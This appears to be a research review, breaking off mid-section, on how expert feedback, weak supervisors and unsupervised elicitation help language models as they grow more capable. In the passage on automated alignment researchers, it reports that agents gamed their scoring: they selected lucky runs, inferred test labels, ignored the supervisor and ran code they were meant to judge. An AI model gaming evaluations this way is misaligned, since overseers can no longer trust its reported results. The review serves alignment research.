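When a model has an ability it isn't using, even feedback that contains no information can help. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 70B could pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers to a user's query. This version had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Adding one example with a random label to the prompt brought its accuracy to within about a percentage point of what correct labels achieved. Since a random label can't teach a model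 what a helpful answer looks like, the example presumably made the task clearer, and the model already had the judgment to do it.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) includes a task built around an arbitrary preference. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the word "sun" counted as better, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. Two equally knowledgeable readers could disagree about these poems without either being wrong. Llama 70B did no better than chance after a procedure that uses no outside labels. It could easily recognise the word, but it had no way of knowing that someone wanted it.

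These categories overlap. People have written a lot about what makes an answer helpful, so a model can learn that preference from its training text. A skill that the model lacks altogether is a kind of missing information, although teaching it usually takes many examples rather than one sentence.

### How each benefit changes with capability

If a missing fact has m equally plausible values, a model guesses it correctly 1/m of the time. Let u be the chance that the model uses the fact correctly once someone states it:

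gain = u − 1/m

Greater capability raises u but doesn't change 1/m, so the benefit of expert feedback grows until the model uses every fact it receives, and then levels off. The benefit falls only if the model gets another way to find those facts, such as a search tool.

For an unused ability, let b be the model's unaided accuracy and a the accuracy it could reach without learning anything new:

gain = a − b

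A weak model has little ability for feedback to bring out, and a strong one may already be using most of its ability. Suppose three increasingly capable models score 8%, 50% and 93% unaided and could reach 10%, 80% and 95% with feedback. The gains are 2, 30 and 2 points, so the benefit rises and then falls.

A more capable model needs less feedback to learn a preference, but only up to a point. A yes-or-no judgment can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying one of n equally plausible preferences takes at least log₂(n) judgments. If the favourite word could be any of 1,024, even a perfect learner needs ten comparisons. A weaker learner needs more because it may not notice what the preferred poems have in common. A model that knows enough about the person to narrow the list to eight words could identify the favourite with three.

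A model's initial score doesn't show which case applies. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. The number of examples the model needs before it improves is a better guide.

### Training a model on its own labels

If a model already has an ability, it may not need an expert's labels to use it. Wen and colleagues tested this with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. It gives each set a score:

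score = α · Σ log P(label | its example and all other labelled examples) − contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Without this second part, the search could give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

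For example, one pair of statements compares how harmless honesty and lying are, and another compares how harmless it is to write correct code and to cheat on its tests. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so there are four consistent sets of labels. The set favouring honesty and correct code scores highest because both choices match the model's existing idea of harmlessness.

The search usually starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so it can escape a bad start.

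The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on three kinds of labels. The 8B model checked the mathematics, and the 70B model did the other tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers) | 65.2 |
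| Identifying which of two bloggers is male | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 |

Training on ICM's labels came within about one point of training on correct labels on three tasks, and outperformed training on crowdworkers' labels on the fourth. On that fourth task, one crowdworker labelled each training pair, while the test used the majority view of four, so the result doesn't show that ICM would outperform careful experts. On the blogging task, five human annotators averaged only 60% accuracy, so training on human judgments would have limited the model's accuracy.

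On common misconceptions, the advantage of correct labels over ICM also shrank with model size, from moderate for the 8B model to about zero for the 70B model. The unused-ability case predicts this, but the comparison involves only two models.

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. A different reward model scored the assistants, so people did not directly confirm the result.

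*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Coherence measures how probable a whole set of answers is under the pretrained model, so choosing the most coherent set favours answers that fit patterns the model has already learned. The theory treats the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised, because a model trained on its own labels still depends on what people wrote in its training text. The preference for "sun" was missing from that text, so a more thorough search for coherent labels would probably not have found it.

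Much simpler methods can produce most of the same improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues had models label examples, used those labels as examples for the next round, and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between an unaided model and one prompted with correct labels. With fine-tuning, a similar method recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

They also found weaknesses in the original evidence. When they ran ICM on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the misconceptions task, the rule for finding contradictions used information from the correct labels, which could have raised ICM's score. On the blogging task, the unaided model scored about 75% in their tests, compared with about 65% originally, possibly because the prompt format differed. Correct labels raised this to only 78%, so most of the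 apparent benefit of labels disappeared with the better baseline.

### Where outside labels still help

The match with correct labels held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten more points, while most of the label-free methods did not improve and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. They suggest that the larger set taught the models something new. If so, the first few thousand labels mainly brought out what the models could already do, and the expert's knowledge mattered more after that.

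Labels can also specify which of several patterns a model should follow. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. One solution in each pair, chosen at random, had a note added saying that a character agreed with it. The note lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

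In one experiment, the methods were supposed to label political statements for factual accuracy, but nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Such labels can be coherent even though they track the wrong property. An expert could expose the problem with a few statements for which political leaning and accuracy would give different labels.

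Rare cases caused another problem when methods for detecting malicious computer commands were given training data that was 99% or 100% safe, as real data might be. Performance was measured as the chance of ranking a safe command sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is random. Only one method exceeded 0.75, and it didn't use this data. It learned instead from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A small amount of reliable supervision on an easy task was therefore more useful than unlabelled data from the real task, but only for the stronger model.

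The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A model's confidence therefore does not reliably show where a person needs to state a preference. These failures are hard to notice in practice because the methods are meant for tasks where nobody has correct labels. The experiments did not include ICM or methods that fine-tune the model, which might do better.

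### Predicting people's values

A model needs little feedback about a preference it can predict from what it knows about a person or group. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how different groups would answer questions, and put the inferred answers in Llama 3.1 70B's prompt as examples. It compared these with examples showing each group's actual majority answers.

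Inferred answers worked about as well as actual ones on new questions. Accuracy was 71.7% with inferred answers and 71.2% with actual ones on surveys from different countries, 81.9% and 81.0% on questions about American politics, and 78.7% and 79.2% on preferences for conversational styles. A judge also scored how well the model's longer answers to political questions represented each group, giving 4.29 out of 5 with inferred answers and 4.44 with actual ones.

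The averages hide large differences between groups. Inferred examples improved accuracy substantially over naming the country alone for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil. They helped for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views may be harder to infer from one another.

Less capable models often needed the actual answers more. On the country surveys, only Llama 3.1 70B, of six models, gained as much from inferred examples as from actual answers, while the others typically gained half to two-thirds as much. OLMo 3 7B did worse with inferred examples than with none on three of the four tasks. But on conversational style, the smaller model in each family gained more from inferred examples than the larger one. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that this task was easy enough for small models to have the relevant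 knowledge.

For groups whose answers the model predicted poorly, asking people the questions where it was least certain worked better than collecting the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. Answers the model can't already predict rule out more possibilities. But the target was always a group's most common answer, so these experiments don't show that a model can infer an individual's wishes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that ICM works when the relevant concept is prominent in the base model.

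### Critiques from an expert with extra information

An expert's information can be useful even when the expert doesn't pass it on. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions. The agents helped simulated airline and retail customers in one setting and bought products from a simulated online shop in the other.

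Each student first attempted the training tasks. Gemma 4 31B, acting as the expert, reviewed every action, explained any mistake, and gave a corrected action. It had information that the student lacked, such as the reference solution and the success criteria. The student then trained on the explanations, the corrections, and its own correct actions. Zeng and colleagues tested the student on new tasks without the expert.

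The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is the normalised gain from full training.

| Setting and student | Before training | Corrected actions only | Critiques and corrections | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 0.29 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 0.17 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 0.12 |
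| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 0.24 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 0.39 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 0.35 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 0.17 |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 0.46 |

In both settings, normalised gain was lower for larger Gemma students, so having less room to improve does not fully explain their smaller improvements. The expert was the same throughout, so it had less of an advantage over a larger student. Even so, Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 and 7.9 points when it acted as its own expert.

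To find out what made the expert useful, Zeng and colleagues varied the expert's prompt for the three smaller students in customer service. The prompt could include detailed instructions, which described the kinds of mistakes to look for, and privileged information, which included the reference solution, the success criteria and the simulated customer's hidden circumstances.

| What the expert received | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
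|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |
| Minimal instructions only | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Minimal instructions and privileged information | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed instructions and privileged information | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

Adding privileged information to the detailed instructions raised success by 7.5 points on average, while adding detailed instructions to the privileged information raised it by only 2.7. Privileged information accounted for 7.4 points of the 9.7-point improvement in one student, Gemma 4 E4B, but only 2.6 points of the 12.5-point improvement in another, Nemotron. The test had 60 tasks, each attempted 16 times, so differences of one or two points could be due to the choice of tasks.

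The privileged information was about the training tasks, so it couldn't have given the students the test answers. It more likely helped the expert find real mistakes and avoid objecting to correct actions. In the earlier formula, this would raise the detection rate and reduce false corrections, but the study did not measure either.

The students also learned more from explanations than from corrections. Students trained on critiques without the corrected actions did better than those trained on corrections without critiques in all eight cases, by 5.0 points on average. Nemotron's 17.7-point difference in the shopping setting accounts for much of that average. Unlike a correction, which gives the right action for one situation, an explanation can state a rule that applies to others, such as checking a customer's order before changing it.

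### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton's experiments on short stories are a useful mixed case. A good story depends on the writer's skill and the reader's taste, and the reader may also know techniques that the writer doesn't. Their expert, Claude Opus 4.1, had instructions to value logical coherence and to mark down clichés and explicit philosophical musings. The weak grader, Qwen3-8B, received the same instructions, but training against its scores recovered only 8% of the gap. Stating these preferences was not enough. The grader also had to recognise a cliché or a break in logic, and the expert may have had other preferences that its instructions didn't mention.

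The second setting, planning alignment experiments, was more technical. Each plan had to fit within about a week's work and a budget of $30,000 a month. When Haiku 4.5 graded its own plans using the expert's grading instructions, it recovered 39% of the gap, or about 7 points on the expert's 100-point scale. Qwen3-8B recovered about 3 points.

The expert could improve the weak grader by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria with guidance on how to score them. For stories, the training loop worked as follows:

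1. The learner writes new stories, and the expert assesses some of them.
2. The expert model writes 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten stories with assessments from both the expert and the weak grader.
3. The researchers test how well each rubric reproduces the expert's judgments on 800 stories, and combine the best three.
4. The learner trains for 50 steps against the weak grader's scores.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average score has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 4. Otherwise, the loop returns to step 1.

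Most of the expert's work was choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. At ten minutes per story, a human expert would spend under two hours on ten stories for a rubric and about 133 hours on the 800 stories for comparison.

Rubrics helped Qwen3-8B recover up to 35% of the gap, but they didn't help Haiku 4.5. In both settings, repeating the loop after the first update brought little improvement. Giving the grader five complete assessments as examples led to over-optimisation even sooner than rubrics did.

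Asking the expert to assess stories on which the weak grader was uncertain, or disagreed with the expert, did not produce clearly better rubrics than choosing stories at random. Quality varied more among rubrics written from the same stories than between ways of choosing stories. Targeted questions did help in the survey experiments. A survey answer directly reveals a group's preference, whereas a story assessment first has to be turned into a general grading rule.

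Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written assessments worked better. With 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more at each update, Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole gap and Qwen3-8B recovered about 80%. Qwen3-8B recovered all of it with 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update. The stronger model could still benefit from the expert, but a short written guide didn't convey what its grader was missing.

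Fine-tuning on too few assessments made Qwen3-8B a worse grader. If a grader is weak and an expert has time for only a few dozen assessments, the expert might therefore do better to write a rubric. A stronger grader may improve little from the same amount of the expert's time.

### Why the expert has to keep giving feedback

If A is an output's advantage, calculated from the grader's scores, and R is the expert's score for it, a small amount of training changes the expert's average score by approximately:

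change ≈ η · average(A · R)

where η is the size of the update. Suppose two stories are equally likely, with advantages of 1 and −1. If the expert gives the first 70 and the second 60, the average is (70 − 60)/2 = 5, so training should improve the expert's opinion. If the expert's scores are reversed, the average is −5 and training should make it worse.

This calculation applies only to the stories the learner currently writes. As training continues, the learner starts writing new kinds of stories that the grader overrates. Ye and Benton found that the approximation usually predicted improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that sudden problems such as incoherence or excessive length may be responsible.

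They also trained new copies of Qwen3-8B from the beginning against graders from different stages of the loop. Training recovered the whole gap with graders updated on the expert's assessments of later stories, but not with a grader that had learned only from the original model's stories. The expert could not have given the later feedback at the start, because the learner had not yet written stories with the faults it described.

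These experiments can't establish how the benefit changes with capability in general, because the two settings differed in task as well as model. Unlike Qwen3-8B, Haiku 4.5 also comes from the same developer as its expert, so its better grading may reflect similar training and preferences as well as greater capability. Testing both learners on both tasks with the same expert would separate some of these effects, and testing whether the results apply to people's preferences would require human experts.

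## Training on the judgments of a weaker supervisor

A model, or student, can improve at a task by training on examples labelled by a supervisor who is worse at the task than the student could become. The student can even outperform the supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and it depends largely on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

Suppose someone labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% wrong through lapses of attention. These mistakes follow no pattern, so a model can't predict them from the text of a new review. It learns the pattern in the correct labels and may label well over 80% of new reviews correctly. But if the person regularly mistakes sarcastic praise for real praise, the mistakes follow a pattern that the model may learn to copy, even if it can recognise sarcasm.

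A pretrained student may also already be able to tell a good review from a bad one. The labels then only have to elicit that ability, so the supervisor doesn't need to know more than the student.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a larger model (the student) on labels from a small model (the supervisor). They compared the student with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

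If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered is:

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

A larger student might reach 72% with the same supervisor and have a ceiling of 90%. Its PGR would be 12/30, or 0.4, even though it is more accurate than the smaller student. A falling PGR can therefore mean that the student's ceiling is rising faster than the accuracy it reaches with the supervisor.

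The results differed considerably between the three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Change as the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2 even for very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Fell |
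| Predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low |

The third task, reward modelling, is closest to how developers use expert feedback, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues leave open why it went so much worse than the language tasks.

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

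Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to reproduce, but human mistakes could be easier because models learn from human text what people tend to say, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. The students had also probably seen similar tasks in their pretraining text, which would make the relevant knowledge easier to bring out than an ability no human has written about.

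The best remedy depended on the task. For language tasks, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their predictions were less reliable. It also could not help with an arbitrary preference the student has no way of knowing, such as the earlier example of preferring poems that mention the sun.

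Training a series of progressively larger models helped on chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. The same method produced only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Reward modelling improved by 10 to 20 percentage points of performance gap recovered (PGR) when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without the preference labels.

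### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, the amount by which its predictions still differ from the supervisor's labels after training. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each quantity is an average squared difference. The student therefore improves on the supervisor by at least the misfit.

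For example, suppose a student that can only fit a straight line learns to predict monthly rent from the number of rooms. The flats come in three equally common sizes, and the table gives rents in hundreds of dollars.

| | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rent | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Supervisor's labels | 12 | 19 | 32 | 3 |
| Student's best line | 11 | 21 | 31 | 1 |

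The student's line differs from the labels by 1, 2 and 1, so the misfit is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. Subtracting this from the supervisor's error of 3 gives the student's error of 1. The student doesn't reproduce the supervisor's uneven mistakes because no straight line can fit them, but it does reproduce the average overestimate of $100 because a line can be too high everywhere.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

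- The measure of error is the squared difference.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels across all inputs, not just a small sample.
- The student is able to represent the true answer.
- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.

The proof treats each list of predictions as a point in space. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor's labels, out of all the points the student can reach. Because the set of reachable points is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. When the student fits straight lines, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the improvement equals the misfit, as in the example.

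In experiments on artificial tasks and on predicting the properties of molecules, the improvement was close to the misfit. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a network satisfies the convexity assumption, but fine-tuning the whole network generally does not.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth is essential. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of a gain. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a good sign only if there is separate reason to trust the student. Being larger isn't reason enough, since the smaller network learned the better representation when there was little pretraining data.

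When several supervisors are available, the theorem suggests choosing the one with the smallest difference between its error and the student's misfit. On one set of molecules, this rule picked the best of eight students. That student's error was 1.07, but the difference was 0.90, so the ideal assumptions did not fully hold. The rule also requires some correct answers to measure each supervisor's error.

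The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best choice. Suppose a second supervisor labels the rents 11.5, 21.5 and 31.5. Its error is 2.25, lower than the first supervisor's 3, but its labels form a straight line, so the student copies them exactly and ends with an error of 2.25 instead of 1. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that choosing or weighting supervisors by their own errors can go wrong in this way by an arbitrarily large factor. An expert with a consistent bias may therefore be a worse teacher than one who makes more mistakes but less consistent ones.

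Later theory extends and qualifies these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds for classification, where the student chooses between categories, and finds that too much training on weak labels causes overfitting there too. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in simple two-layer networks under which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Under those conditions, reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

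Most explanations of how a student outperforms its supervisor require the student to have more capacity, train under stronger constraints, or stop training before it learns the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a case that needs none of these. The supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, and the student trains to completion on new examples labelled by the supervisor. Since several mechanisms can produce the same improvement, observing a gain in an experiment isn't enough to identify its cause.

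### Different strengths and shared mistakes

A weak supervisor may also know things the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether students gain more from supervisors who make different mistakes. They measured the similarity of two models as:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

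The correction for chance is necessary because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. The measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

The experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the published differences.

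| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also had all the supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% |

The supervisor was smaller than the student, but it had trained on correct labels and was initially better at these tasks. Using the averages, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46, with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. Training on correct labels does not always give the best result a student could reach, because the supervisor gets some questions right that the student would still get wrong after that training.

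The student trained by the weaker supervisor correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation of what the student already knew. The supervisor's student also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the other student got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. The 42.2% figure may overstate this transfer, since even two copies of a model trained on the same labels make somewhat different mistakes.

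Similarity between supervisor and student had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation, so it is useful for choosing a supervisor but far from decisive. These correlations also don't establish that similarity affects improvement. Testing that would require making a supervisor's mistakes less similar to the student's without changing the supervisor's accuracy.

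Shared mistakes also affect models that judge answers. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B, at 41% to 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy.

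Mistakes shared by supervisor and student could become a greater problem as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A strong AI supervisor may therefore miss the same faults as its student and have less to teach it. Human experts might contribute more because their mistakes are different, but the experiments did not include them.

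### Automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem of learning from a weaker supervisor. Each copy acted as an automated alignment researcher that could propose methods, write code, train models and share findings with the others. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

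The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days hand-tuning existing methods, so the comparison is uneven.

Many of the agents' methods estimated which labels were reliable. One used the supervisor's confidence and the student's predictions to estimate how likely each weak label was to be wrong, then trained the student on corrected labels, and reached 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the text, and reached 0.75. These methods use the student's knowledge as well as the supervisor's, so their success doesn't show that the supervisor's labels contained nearly all the information the student needed.

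Choosing which labels to train on is a promising approach elsewhere too. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats this choice as the central problem, because confidently wrong labels do the most damage when a student handles unfamiliar kinds of examples.

The methods would probably score below 0.97 on new data, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky training runs or work out individual test labels. In other tests, agents ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each mathematics problem, or ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

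Transfer to other tasks is therefore a better test. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics. On checking code, it reached 0.47, about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the initial predictions it depended on were much less accurate.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the most effective one, but the research post identifies it as the label-correction method that had reached 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. According to the post, Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels.

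The agents did better when humans gave each one a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, but still reached nearly three times the human PGR. Requiring them to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made them worse, because they could no longer run a quick check before committing to a full experiment. The finding about the fixed sequence comes from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

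More specific advice from experts did not help in a later study of a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and gave one to each of 30 runs. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either.

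The experts' knowledge could still be useful, since every run began by reading published research, but one more idea seems to have added little to what the agents could already find. The experts also couldn't refine their ideas as results came in. The two studies differ in task, agents and type of advice, so they don't establish that direction becomes less useful as agents improve. In both, people still chose what to measure and designed the checks against cheating.

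### AlphaGo Zero and the game's result

The game of Go provides an older example of a learner surpassing the people it could have learned from. Earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning to predict expert moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started with random moves and improved by repeating three steps:

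1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose directly.
2. The rules of the game determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves favoured by the search and the winner of the game.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p

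Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network, respectively, give each possible move. The network learns from the search, which improves as the network does, while the results keep the search's judgments tied to what wins.

To compare AlphaGo Zero with a system that learned from experts, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict moves in human games. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Even then, it remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting expert moves. Experts could have saved AlphaGo Zero some time, since it learned "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn as beginners, only late in training.

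After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (DeepMind, 2017). A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11 and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, so this comparison is the closest test of whether expert moves lowered the final strength. However, AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features and an additional method of evaluating positions, which could explain part of the gap.

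The expert was replaceable because Go has a reliable signal of success that takes almost no effort to obtain. The longer run produced 29 million games, and the rules determined the winner of each one. Mathematics problems with checkable answers have a similar signal, but a research plan or a story has no equivalent of a final score. Without such a signal, a student has no independent evidence that its supervisor is wrong. It can improve on the supervisor only through abilities it already has or through patterns in the labels that the supervisor's errors don't follow.

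## Criticism and correction from someone who could not do the task

A common argument holds that expert feedback loses its value as models improve. It has four premises:

1. Feedback helps only when the expert finds an error.
2. Better models make fewer errors.
3. The errors that remain are harder to find.
4. Experts also object to some correct answers, and once errors are rare, these false corrections do more harm than the true ones do good.

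If all four premises hold, the expert should stop commenting once the model passes a certain level of capability. The table uses the earlier accounting formula to show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three sets of invented rates.

| Learner's error rate | Feedback repairs 30% of errors, spoils 3% of right answers | Repairs 15%, spoils 3% | Repairs 30%, spoils 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
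| 40% | +10.2 | +4.2 | +11.8 |
| 20% | +3.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 |
| 10% | +0.3 | −1.2 | +2.7 |
| 5% | −1.4 | −2.1 | +1.2 |
| 1% | −2.7 | −2.8 | 0.0 |

The benefit of feedback shrinks in every column, but whether feedback becomes harmful depends mostly on the false corrections. If the learner gives up a right answer only three times in a thousand, feedback does no net harm even at an error rate of 1%.

### Testing the first three premises

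The first premise is too strong. An expert who tells a model about a new refund policy before it answers has helped without finding an error. Models also fix many mistakes that nobody has pointed out. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang et al., 2026) gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet up to 20 rounds on the same problem, and let them see all their earlier attempts and any feedback on them. GPT-5 then classified 6,630 cases in which an answer changed from wrong to right, and attributed only 47.7% of them to the feedback. In the rest, the model had found the mistake itself, gone back to the instructions, or changed its answer for no clear reason. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on 76 of 100 sampled cases.

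The second premise is true for a fixed set of tasks, but people give better models harder work. GPT-5 mini solved over 90% of the AIME 2025 competition problems when it could review its own answers, but only 62.5% of a sample of olympiad problems from OmniMath on its first attempt. An expert who moves to harder problems along with the model will still see plenty of errors.

Some evidence supports the third premise. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model tried to persuade judges of an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell as the models improved. However, ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice than a wrong answer that a model has been assigned to defend.

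### How models respond to false corrections

The fourth premise depends partly on how readily the learner defers to feedback. Tu and colleagues tested this by telling two models in every round that their answer was incorrect, or in every round that it was correct, regardless of what they had written. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the best of 20 rounds, averaged over three runs.

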